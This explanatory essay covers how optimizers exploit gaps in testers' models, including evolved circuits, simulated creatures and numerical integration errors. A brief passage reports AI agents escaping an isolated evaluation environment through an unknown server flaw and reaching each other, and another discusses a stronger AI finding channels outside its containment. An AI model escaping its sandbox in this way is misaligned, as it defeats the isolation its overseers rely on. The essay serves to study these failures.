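# Exploits outside the tester's model of the environment

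## What a tester's model of the environment is and how it can be wrong

Engineers seldom test a system where it will be used. They run a robot's controller in a physics simulator before it drives real motors, check a circuit against the rules of digital logic before a factory makes the chip, and give an AI agent its tasks on a computer they believe to be offline. Every such test relies on a description of the world that leaves something out. The omission is usually harmless, but it becomes a problem when the system was produced by a search for high scores, because the search can settle on a strategy that works only because of something the description omits or gets wrong. Researchers have reported cases since the mid-1990s, at first from simulated animals and evolved circuits, later from robots, and in 2026 from AI agents that got out of a test environment.

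### The parts of a test

An *optimizer* is any process that searches for whatever scores best, such as an evolutionary algorithm, a learning algorithm, an AI agent or a person trying out designs. The score is the *objective*, called a fitness function in evolutionary methods and a reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The *environment model* is what the tester assumes the test environment contains. The *test harness* is the software and equipment that run the test, give the system its inputs and calculate the score.

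A *channel* is any route by which a system can receive information from its surroundings or affect them. A tester's model of the environment is partly a list of channels, with the unstated assumption that there are no others. That assumption may be wrong because the harness, a physical computer with files, cables and a clock, is part of the real world as well as the test and may offer channels that nobody listed.

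The most explicit kind of environment model is a *simulator*, a program that computes how a modelled environment responds to actions. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, describe a robot's task by its possible states, the available actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward, and a rule for what the sensors report. The author of a simulator has to write both rules, and hopes that

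$$T_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s, a) \approx T_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s, a), \qquad O_{\text{sim}}(z \mid s) \approx O_{\text{real}}(z \mid s).$$

Here $T$ gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $O$ gives the probability of sensor reading $z$ in state $s$. No simulator gets either exactly right. Most treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, but real limbs bend under load. Few include the battery, even though a drop in its voltage lowers the torque the motors can deliver.

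Some of these errors are much easier to fix than others. If the simulated floor is too slippery, measurements on the real machine will give a better value for the friction. But if the program lacks a mechanism altogether, no setting of its parameters will help, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and machine learning, points out. For example, if the real machine has a cable that twists and the program doesn't include the cable, changing the friction won't add it.

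An engineering abstraction is also an environment model, although nobody runs it as a program. A transistor's voltages vary continuously, but digital designers treat it as a switch that is either on or off. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) explain in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that for this to be legitimate, designers must prevent whatever they have ignored from influencing how the finished circuit behaves. They do this by following design rules, such as using a global clock to keep the brief in-between voltages of a switching transistor from affecting the rest of the circuit. The on/off model is therefore accurate for circuits whose designers followed the rules. An optimizer that rearranges real components and receives only a score does not have to follow these rules, and the circuit that Thompson (1997) evolved on a physical chip in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic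 in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* did not follow them.

Much of a tester's model of the environment is never written down. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues observe in *Specification gaming* (2020) that a designer's false assumptions are likely to be details the designer never thought about. They imagine a system for optimising road traffic whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. Lehman, Clune and colleagues report a real case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand anecdotes. An evolutionary program for repairing faulty software scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, which left the harness with nothing to compare, and it gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its rivals. The experimenters had evidently assumed, without stating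 it, that candidates could not tamper with the answers.

A tester's belief that a machine is offline is of the same sort. OpenAI (2026) reported that its ExploitGym evaluation environment gave models no direct internet access, but that models got online through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages. The agents could also reach one another, although Redwood Research, an outside group that examined the incident, said they were meant to be fully isolated.

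### One cart, two exploits

These errors can have different effects, as an invented example shows. A company wants a small delivery cart to cross a storeroom as fast as possible. A panel 2 cm thick runs most of the way across the room, and the cart is supposed to drive round the end of it. In the middle of the panel is a sliding door for staff, which opens when an infrared sensor picks up a signal. The simulator's programmer modelled the panel as a solid wall and left out the door and its sensor, because neither seemed relevant to the cart.

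The simulator checks for collisions ten times a second. The cart is 20 cm long, and at 3 metres per second it covers 30 cm between checks. It needs to cover only 22 cm to go from wholly in front of the panel to wholly behind it. So with the right timing, a cart driven at the panel at full speed passes through it in the simulator without a recorded collision. A search for fast crossings will favour carts that do this. On the real floor, the cart hits the panel. This is a *model-only exploit*, a strategy that scores well only because the environment model is wrong, and fails in reality.

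Now suppose that the cart measures distances with infrared pulses, and that its controller can set the pulse rate. At one rate, the pulses happen to trigger the door's sensor. A real cart that drove up to the panel while pulsing at that rate would open the door and avoid the detour. In the simulator, the same cart drives up to a wall and stays there, so it gets a very low score. This is a *reality-only exploit*, a strategy that works in reality through a channel the environment model lacks, so tests in the model cannot reveal it.

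Roboticists call the difference between a system's performance in simulation and on real hardware the *reality gap*, or sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout and colleagues use a stricter vocabulary, in which the reality gap lies between the two environments and the "performance gap" is its effect on one particular policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions):

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \lvert J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \rvert,$$

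where $J$ is the total reward that the policy can expect. The absolute value conceals something. For the cart that rams the panel, $J_{\text{sim}}$ is high and $J_{\text{real}}$ is low; for the cart that opens the door it is the other way round. Both gaps may be equally large, but a company normally measures the gap only for controllers it has decided to build, and it builds the ones that did well in simulation. The ramming cart gets built, and the damage appears on its first day as lost performance. That discovery can be costly (Aljalbout and colleagues warn of danger to the robot and to people near it), but it is a discovery, and the programmer can go back and check for collisions more often.

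Simulated scores would not lead anyone to build the door-opening cart, even after ten million more runs, because the simulator does not include the sensor. To find the strategy, the optimizer needs information about the real world that the simulator does not provide. It may run its trials on physical hardware from the start, or keep learning after deployment. An AI agent may already know from what it has read how automatic doors work. When the strategy does appear, the company may mistake it for an improvement because deliveries arrive early. If the company was relying on the panel to keep carts away from its staff, it has lost a safeguard even though its deliveries are faster.

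Some surprises on deployment do not involve an exploit. *Physical AI* describes a hypothetical fleet of robots that open kitchen drawers. The simulated robot opens the drawer easily, but at one site the real robot's pulls stall, and a force-sensing gripper reveals a soft-close damper that the simulated drawer lacks. The omission hurt the robot's performance, but the robot pulled in an ordinary way that did not rely on the omission to succeed. The ramming cart, by contrast, succeeded only because of an error in the model. A search makes that kind of dependence more likely because it keeps whatever scores well, regardless of the reason.

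### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Many of the best-documented cases come from evolutionary algorithms. The algorithm starts with a population of candidate designs, often random ones, each coded as a string of symbols that serves as its genome. The harness builds or simulates every candidate and scores it with the fitness function. Selection then gives high scorers more offspring than low scorers. Crossover makes a new string by joining part of one parent's string to part of another's, and mutation changes a few symbols at random. The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats, sometimes thousands of times. Thompson, for example, kept a population of 50 strings of 1,800 bits. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with the top-ranked string producing twice as many offspring, on average, as the middle-ranked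 one. Pairs of parents crossed over with probability 0.7, and each new string underwent 2.7 mutations on average. The algorithm receives only the score from the test, so a candidate that exploits a fault in the simulator is as likely to be selected as one that gets the same score by doing the job.

### Right physics, wrong score

The same indifference produces a failure that looks much like the ramming cart but has a different cause. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated physical world. Their bodies were made of connected blocks, and simple neural networks applied torque at the joints; body and network evolved together. Lehman and colleagues report that when Sims first tried to evolve locomotion on land, he measured fitness as a creature's average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He had hoped for clever limbs or snakelike movement, but the creatures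 evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them a little further.

A rough calculation shows why being tall raised the score. When a rigid pole $h$ metres tall topples about its foot, its centre of mass moves about $h/2$ metres sideways. Over a ten-second trial, that averages about $h/20$ metres per second, so doubling the height doubles the score. Growing taller also needs none of the coordination that walking does.

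Nothing was wrong with the physics here. Tall things do fall over, and a real tower of the same proportions would have earned the same marks. The fault lay in the objective, which rewarded ground speed when Sims wanted locomotion. His remedy changed when the scoring began. He first ran each simulation with friction and the creature's own joint forces switched off, until its centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go, and only then started to measure its speed. (There were other mishaps, and Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, mentions a reel of "bloopers" in which creatures cheated in unexpected ways.)

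One way to tell these failures apart is to imagine running the same strategy in a flawless simulator. Sims's falling creatures would keep their scores. The ramming cart would lose its score at the panel, and the door-opening cart would gain one. *Physical AI* describes a robotic case similar to Sims's, in which a success test counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if it would not hold in a real fixture. More accurate contact forces would not make that test stricter, so somebody has to redefine success.

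The distinction between a misspecified fitness function and a faulty model of the environment is not always clear. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-vetted model of the forces between the atoms as the fitness function. The search placed every atom at the same point in space. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a misspecified fitness function, but one could equally call it a model-only exploit, because the energy model served as both the fitness function and the simulated environment. Krakovna and colleagues do not make this distinction. They count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so a bad reward and a faulty simulator both lead to "specification gaming".

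The difference still matters to a tester because it determines where to look. Someone watching the simulations could see Sims's creatures topple and the simulated cart go through a wall, but could not have discovered the door that way.

### A stronger optimizer

These distinctions matter more because the optimizer that later acts in the world is often stronger than the one tested. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way around a slightly misspecified task, while a poorer algorithm finds none and can end up closer to what the designer intended. A clean result may therefore reflect the limits of the tested system more than the soundness of the test.

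Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an essay on why people may be unable to foresee what an AI system will do, uses tic-tac-toe as an example. The game is small enough to search to the end, so a person who knows the basic strategies can hold even a perfect player to a draw. But this guarantee covers only moves on the grid. Every game runs on a real computer, and a machine that can use its own transistors as a radio transmitter has options outside the grid. The essay also considers agents that know facts their testers do not. Someone in the eleventh century who was shown a sketch of an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a room. Similarly, a tester who lacks the relevant knowledge could see an agent's whole strategy and still be unable to add the missing channel to the environment model.

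Searching harder inside a simulator tends to reveal more exploits that work only in the simulator, and the programmer can fix the simulator after each one. It is much less clear whether the search supports any conclusion about channels that the simulator lacks. A more capable system, with more knowledge and more contact with the world, is best placed to find those channels, so it is also unclear what a test inside a simulator can show about a stronger optimizer acting in the world.

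## Evolved circuits that used physics their designers had left out

A search can exploit physical effects missing from its designers' model only if it tests candidates on the physical system. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex evolved electronic circuits this way. Their harness loaded every candidate circuit onto physical hardware, let it run and measured the output. Engineers call this *intrinsic evolution*. In *extrinsic evolution*, a computer simulates all the candidates and somebody builds the winner. Some of the Sussex circuits worked by means that no circuit diagram would have shown. The researchers probed the hardware to find out how these circuits worked, but succeeded only in part.

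### A tone discriminator with no clock

Adrian Thompson's 1996 experiment used a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a chip whose logic and wiring a computer can rewrite by sending it a string of bits. This one had a 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs taken from its four neighbours, and could also pass a neighbour's signal straight across. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner and set every other cell to a constant value. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so his genomes were 1,800 bits long. The chip's wiring cannot join two outputs together, so no string of bits could damage it, and Thompson did not have to rule out any design in advance.

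The task was to tell two tones apart. The input was a square wave (a voltage that flips between high and low) at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output had to be a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the wave, or with a resistor and a capacitor to filter it, but Thompson allowed neither. Each of his hundred cells responded within 5 nanoseconds, and one cycle of the 1 kHz wave lasts 200,000 times as long. Thompson recalls that many people thought it could not be done.

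To score a candidate, the harness reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in an order that it reshuffled every time. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. The fitness was

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\, k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t \,\right|,$$

where $i_t$ is the integrator's reading at the end of tone $t$, $S_1$ is the set of five 1 kHz tones and $S_{10}$ is the set of five 10 kHz tones. A candidate scores well if its average output voltage is very different for the two frequencies. Because the formula takes the absolute value, it doesn't matter which tone gets the high voltage.

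The constants, $k_1 = 1/30730.746$ and $k_2 = 1/30527.973$, correct a small flaw in the apparatus. The integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a circuit that only connected its input to its output scored slightly above zero. With both constants set to 1, the population got stuck on such circuits. Thompson measured the discrepancy and chose values that gave these circuits a score of zero. The constants differ by less than 0.7%, so a very small measurement error was enough to stop the search.

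Measuring the output voltage also mattered. In earlier attempts, the harness recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1. These attempts failed, Thompson argues, because evolution needs a path of very small improvements, each of which is rewarded. The version that worked gave credit for any change in the average voltage, including changes a digital designer would ignore.

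Each test took five seconds, so playing the tones to 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations comes to about two weeks. The whole experiment took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on a different project.

An oscilloscope on the output pin showed how the best candidate changed over that time. In the first generation it gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and it scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By generation 220 it was roughly copying the input to the output. By generation 1,100 the output held almost perfectly at 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone, but not for the other. By generation 1,400 it no longer held steady for the 1 kHz tone, and was instead mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. By generation 2,550 the waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800 the high and low outputs had swapped places. The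 last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and the output did not visibly change over the next thousand generations. The final circuit's output switched cleanly when the input tone changed, with no delay that Thompson could see.

### Gates that had stopped doing logic

A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that a slight rise drives the output to one of its limits. The on/off model holds as long as the output reaches that limit before the inputs change again. Feedback loops, in which a gate's output alters that same gate's input, can break this condition, so digital designers usually let feedback act only on clock ticks.

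Thompson's corner of the chip had no clock, and the evolved design was full of feedback loops, so a cell's inputs could change while its output was still changing. The circuit's behavior therefore depended on in-between voltages and on the exact time a signal took to travel between cells. Signs of this appeared as early as generation 220, when the best circuit's output carried a ripple faster than the chip can switch between logic levels, at a voltage slightly below the normal high. Thompson describes the evolved circuit as a continuous-time dynamical system rather than a digital one, even though it consisted entirely of logic gates.

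Thompson argues that nobody could have designed such a circuit on paper, because the designer would have to solve coupled differential equations covering every piece of metal, oxide and silicon. Engineers avoid this by dividing a system into parts and restricting how the parts can affect one another, which also rules out much of what the silicon can do. He thinks it reasonable to claim that his circuit uses far less silicon than a human design for the same job, though he admits that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

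### Cells with no wire to the output

To find out which cells contributed to the circuit's behavior, Thompson first traced every path along which a signal could reach the output and removed the cells and wires that were not on any of these paths. He assumed that every input to a function unit could affect its output, even where the logical function implied otherwise, because he did not know how these units behave inside feedback loops. About half of the cells and wires remained.

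Thompson next looked for the largest set of cells he could freeze without harming the circuit's performance. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1 and ran a longer version of the fitness test. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and tried another. This went wrong in the top-left corner, where some cells had too little effect for the program to detect a loss as it clamped each one, but the loss was obvious once they were all clamped. Thompson took over in that corner, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to look for rare spikes.

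The working circuit came down to 32 cells. Some of them were missing from the diagram of connected paths: no wire led from their function units to the output, but clamping them made the circuit worse. For the ones in the top-left corner the damage was slight, such as stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping another, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit, although no neighbouring cell used the output of its function unit. (Two live connections did cross that cell on their way elsewhere.)

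Thompson had therefore shown that these cells influenced the rest of the circuit by some route other than the normal wires between cells. He guessed that the route might be the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells.

He and a colleague later studied the circuit further and found that when the input voltage goes high, the circuit settles into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds and stays there until the input drops. The high part of the wave lasts 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. The output is correct within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, so the circuit somehow responds to the length of a pulse during which none of its gates is doing anything. The researchers looked for hidden activity by measuring the chip's power consumption, routing internal signals to an external pin, and using a purpose-built detector for very brief pulses,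 but they found none.

This work largely explained the unwired cells. They lie on or right beside connections whose delays are critical, and changing those delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. The timing remained unexplained. No simulation of the whole circuit distinguished the tones, however the researchers adjusted its delays and capacitances, and a copy made from separate small chips failed too. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), attribute the timing to a subtle analogue property, "possibly parasitic capacitance", which is the unintended ability of conductors to store a little charge. That is still a guess, although the researchers had ruled out most of the alternatives, including the chip being heated by its own activity.

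### How closely the circuit was tied to its silicon

In popular accounts, the circuit worked only on the exact patch of silicon where it had evolved. Similar claims appear in some of the technical literature. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, writes that it "failed to work" on another chip or on another area of the same chip. Lehman and colleagues say it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

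Thompson's own measurements show a weaker dependence. He loaded the entire final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been the best lost about 7% of its fitness, but another, which had never run there before, came within 0.1% of perfect fitness. After only 100 more generations of evolution in the new region, performance was perfect again. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, the former best again lost fitness, and another circuit again worked perfectly.

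The circuit relied on peculiarities of the cells it evolved on, but only for the last few per cent of its performance, and the population could adapt to new cells in a fiftieth of the generations the original run took. Layzell's wording is defensible if "work" means giving a perfectly steady output, and he adds that relatively few further generations restored the circuit. On a different chip of the same model, the circuit performed worse but did not fail completely.

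Thompson tested the effect of temperature informally. The circuit had evolved with the chip's case at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees. At that temperature, its output was a steady 0 volts for any frequency below 1.6 kHz and a steady 5 volts for any above 4.5 kHz, and it flickered in between. The test tones, at 1 kHz and 10 kHz, were well outside this band. Heating or cooling the chip moved the band up or down. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C with a nearby 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts. In both cases the circuit still distinguished the tones, with some errors.

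The drift occurs because a circuit without a clock can only keep time by the behaviour of its own components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays all change with temperature. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range that the population had met during evolution, and he did not think one could reasonably expect more. It would still make a poor product, because most commercial chips work over a range of around 60 degrees either side of normal, according to Layzell. Thompson planned to evolve later circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures.

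Xilinx discontinued this family of chips soon afterwards, and manufacturers stopped publishing what each configuration bit does, which halted this kind of experiment for years. It became possible again when outsiders worked out the bit format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used this FPGA to measure how much nominally identical chips differ. They designed a simple oscillator by hand, with a signal passing through every cell in the chip's central column, and loaded it onto four chips of the same model in the same room. The chips oscillated at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. The four circuits are identical on a logic diagram, but any evolved design that depends on exact delays will behave differently on each chip.

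Researchers have since repeated Thompson's experiment on newer hardware. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a tone discriminator evolved on an iCE40 FPGA, which shows that the original result did not depend on one discontinued chip.

### A gate that ran through the oscilloscope

Thompson's circuit was hard to explain partly because nobody can probe the inside of an FPGA. Layzell got round this by building the Evolvable Motherboard, on which instruments can reach any point in the circuit. The board has a matrix of about 1,500 electronic switches, and experimenters plug in smaller boards carrying transistors or other components. The genome sets the switches to control which component pins are connected.

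Layzell started with a NOT gate, which turns a high input into a low output and vice versa. In one run he seeded the population with a poor single-transistor gate of his own design. The best score tripled over about 470 generations. The evolved gate still had just one transistor, and its input, output and power supply were attached at much the same points. The main change was that every spare connection now joined the transistor to the 0-volt line. Each closed switch on the board has a resistance of about 50 ohms, so several in parallel conduct better than one. An engineer who treated the switches as perfect wires would have seen no purpose in the extra connections.

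Another run started from random strings and produced a nearly perfect gate after 2,500 generations. The gate had no connection to the 0-volt line, which it should have needed to return current to the supply. The current was returning through the oscilloscope that Layzell was using to watch the output. An oscilloscope's input has a very high resistance, in this case 10 million ohms, to avoid disturbing the circuit. A little current still gets through, and this gate needed very little. When Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working.

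Layzell then tried a different way of encoding circuits and gave the algorithm ten transistors. It evolved a gate that worked without the oscilloscope but used eight transistors, far more than the job requires. Unplugging any of the eight made the gate fail. But whichever transistor Layzell removed, at least one of the 50 circuits in the population scored above 75% of the maximum when retested. Thompson had seen much the same when he moved his population across the chip. In both experiments the best circuit was fragile, but a close relative of it worked despite the change.

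### The evolved radio

Layzell's next target was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal with no input. In a conventional oscillator, a capacitor releasing its charge through a resistor sets the pace. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he wanted to see whether evolution could reach a precise frequency, 25 kHz, using ten transistors and no capacitors. Bird and Layzell give the fitness function as

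$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - \lvert f_{\text{target}} - f \rvert\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60\ \text{Hz},\\[2ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60\ \text{Hz}. \end{cases}$$

The harness took 20 samples of the output, 100 microseconds apart. Here $a$ is the average amplitude of the signal, $f$ is its average frequency, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest frequencies among the samples. The ratio $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$ is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and smaller for an unsteady one. The expression in brackets is largest when $f$ equals the target. The constant $k$ is a property of the converter that turned frequency into a voltage for the computer to read. Layzell set it so that 25 kHz gave 3 volts.

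The amplitude term helped the search get started. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, and preliminary runs that rewarded only genuine oscillation made no progress, so Layzell gave credit for any output signal, even noise. The 60 Hz limit guarded against interference from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz and leaks into laboratory equipment as hum. Without the limit, a candidate circuit might have scored points for frequency by passing on the hum.

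Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing a signal within 1% of the target frequency with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. No earlier oscillator evolved on physical hardware had reached its target frequency.

Some other circuits also got high scores, but an oscilloscope showed no stable oscillation, only a signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were picking up and amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory. The harness measured the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to score well. It was also strong enough to register, since the converter could detect any signal above 10 millivolts.

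A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input with extremely high impedance (opposition to the flow of current). An aerial collects so little power that an ordinary input would drain the signal away. The motherboard's copper tracks served as the aerial. They led to an open programmable switch, which acted as the receiver's input. A circuit diagram shows an open switch as a gap, but the physical switch had an impedance of at least 100 million ohms.

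The evidence for the high impedance is good. When somebody held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed up, then fell if the person was earthed. An electrometer, an instrument for detecting electric charge, behaves the same way. The evidence that the radio signals came from the PCs is less direct, and Bird and Layzell introduce their account of the signals with "it seems". Later retellings dropped the hedge and simplified the story. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes Layzell as having reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor", but describes a single circuit that passed a computer's hum straight into the oscilloscope. There were several such circuits, and their scores came from the frequency converter.

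The radio resembles Sims's toppling creatures in that the objective was at fault. Layzell wanted an oscillator, but the fitness function rewarded a steady signal at the output, wherever it came from. A circuit could score by relaying radio waves only because there were radio waves in the room, and in a simulator without them this would have been impossible. The experimenters had guarded against the mains hum, but not against signals from the computers.

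### A soldering iron and a faulty wire

Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains, despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering of the mains. The iron was not driving them, because when the experimenters loaded such a circuit onto the board afresh, it worked whether the iron was on or off. However, it oscillated only if the computer set the board's switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell infer that the oscillation depended on some starting condition, such as a charge that built up only when the switches closed in a particular sequence. The circuit was also sensitive to tiny disturbances in its power supply, and unplugging the iron apparently caused one.

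Jason Lohn, who led research on evolvable systems at NASA's Ames Research Center, described a similar dependence to Salon. Experimenters sometimes discovered that they had been powering their circuits through a faulty wire. When they replaced the wire, many of the most promising circuits, which had evolved with the fault present, often stopped working.

### Two simulations of evolved circuits

The successful oscillators were difficult to explain. When Bird and Layzell swapped the transistors for nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Their measurements on a typical circuit ruled out one known trick, which is to combine two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency to produce a slower beat. The circuits also did not oscillate in a simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance Bird and Layzell expected the physical circuit to have. They suspect that the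 board's switches play an important part, but they could measure only at the ends of each switch.

Layzell had more success with circuits that relied on the oscilloscope. He simulated one in SPICE, a standard program for analysing circuits, with a resistor representing the oscilloscope, and the simulated circuit worked. This confirmed that the oscilloscope had been part of the circuit. He already knew what to add, because the physical circuit had stopped when he unplugged the oscilloscope. The oscilloscope was also easy to model, since only its resistance mattered. For the oscillators, nobody had identified the missing part, and adding everything the experimenters expected to matter did not supply it.

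Searches in simulation can also produce designs that surprise an engineer, provided that the simulator contains what the design needs. Layzell describes an earlier experiment in which Thompson evolved an oscillator in a simulation of 100 logic gates, each with a delay of about a nanosecond. It reached 4 kHz, extremely slow for such fast gates, by using the beat between two fast oscillations. The search could do this because the simulator included the gate delays. In Layzell's experiments, every trial took place on physical hardware, so the searches could use the oscilloscope's resistance and the PCs' radio waves without anyone having to include them. Bird and Layzell argue that this is impossible in a simulation, because its programmer has to decide in advance how a circuit can interact with its surroundings.

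### Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that made itself a new kind of sensor in this way. In 1958 Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), described experiments with platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution. When current flows between the electrodes, iron threads grow along the paths where it is strongest, and threads that carry no current dissolve. Pask rewarded the dish with more current, which let more thread grow, but he did not specify what form the growth should take.

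*Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) recounts how Pask and a fellow cybernetician, Stafford Beer, first tried this with sound. They hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London and rewarded the dish for responding to the noise of the dawn traffic. In later experiments, Pask grew a network of threads that could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone after about half a day of training. Other dishes became sensitive to magnetism or acidity. Pask used no genome or population, but his trials were as physical as Layzell's, and vibration, temperature and magnetic fields could all affect the threads even though nobody had provided inputs for them.

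There is much less evidence for the ear than for the evolved circuits. Beer could not remember exactly how he and Pask had rewarded the dish. Bird and Di Paolo lacked clear information about the experimental details and knew of no independent replication.

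## Simulated creatures and controllers that exploited errors in the simulator

Thompson's circuit evolved slowly because every test ran in real time. Physics simulations often run much faster than real time, so researchers who evolve bodies and controllers usually test them in software first. A search in a simulator can exploit mistakes anywhere in the program, from the routine that moves objects forward in time to the formulas for the forces between them. The exploits it finds are mostly model-only.

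### Energy from the time step

A simulator advances in short time steps. At each step, it calculates how fast everything is changing, treats those rates as constant until the next step, and moves everything accordingly. Euler's method is the simplest way of doing this, and Sims's simulator used it at first. Lehman and colleagues report that it worked well for ordinary movement, but that errors could build up when parts moved fast. When Sims evolved creatures to swim, some twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

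A weight on a frictionless spring shows where the energy comes from. Let $x$ be the weight's position, $v$ its velocity, $m$ its mass and $k$ the stiffness of the spring. The weight swings back and forth with angular frequency $\omega = \sqrt{k/m}$, and its energy is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}m(v^2 + \omega^2x^2)$. One Euler step gives

$$x_{j+1} = x_j + h v_j, \qquad v_{j+1} = v_j - h\omega^2 x_j.$$

Putting these values into the formula for the energy gives

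$$\begin{aligned} E_{j+1} &= \tfrac{1}{2}m\left[(v_j - h\omega^2 x_j)^2 + \omega^2(x_j + h v_j)^2\right] \\ &= \tfrac{1}{2}m\left[v_j^2 + \omega^2 x_j^2 + h^2\omega^2\left(v_j^2 + \omega^2 x_j^2\right)\right] \\ &= (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_j. \end{aligned}$$

The terms containing $x_jv_j$ cancel, and the remainder is always positive. A real frictionless spring would have constant energy, but the simulated one gains energy at every step. *Symplectic integration methods* (Roussel, 2019) derives the same factor, and Durham University's *Harmonic motion* shows that a simulated pendulum also gains energy, however small the step is.

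The growth depends heavily on speed. This is the factor by which the energy grows in one simulated second:

| Angular frequency | Time step 0.01 s (100 steps) | Time step 0.001 s (1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rad/s (1.6 swings per second) | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 rad/s (3.2 swings per second) | 51 | 1.5 |
| 50 rad/s (8 swings per second) | 4.9 billion | 12 |

A programmer who tested the simulator on slow movements might see nothing wrong, but a search that rewards speed favours any body that moves into the bottom row. Small parts make this easier because $\omega^2 = k/m$, so a part 25 times lighter swings five times as fast on the same spring, which is the difference between the top row and the bottom one. Sims's creatures had muscles instead of springs, and the simulated water resisted them, so these figures do not apply to them directly. But twitching would still help them whenever the errors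 added energy faster than the water removed it.

A very small change to the program cures the spring. If the simulator updates the position first and then uses the new position to update the velocity, Roussel shows that it exactly conserves a quantity close to the true energy. The energy then wobbles slightly but doesn't keep growing. Other methods err in the opposite direction. Harvey Mudd College's *Differential Equations* plots the energy of the same oscillator under a Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the forces several times within each step, and the energy slowly drifts downward. Tighter error limits make the drift smaller but do not reverse it. A creature that twitched in that simulator would gain nothing from the error, so a search for speed would have no reason to favour it. (Sims himself moved to a Runge-Kutta method that adjusts its own step size.)

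Better integration does not eliminate the problem. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 on a commercial physics engine, with a time step of 0.05 seconds. Some creatures evolved movements so violent that the engine could not calculate how to keep their joints together. It then produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey stopped a creature's trial if the engine issued too many warnings, and they also checked for implausibly high speeds. A shorter time step would have been more stable but slower, and a run of 300 creatures over 50 to 100 generations already took four to eight hours. After trying other engines too, they concluded that all of them were unstable in some situations, and that creatures would almost inevitably evolve to trigger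 that instability.

### Bodies that pass through the ground

A simulator keeps objects solid by checking for overlapping shapes at each step and pushing them apart. Sims's creatures exploited a fault in this routine when he selected them for jumping. If a creature brought the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the resulting error threw it into the air.

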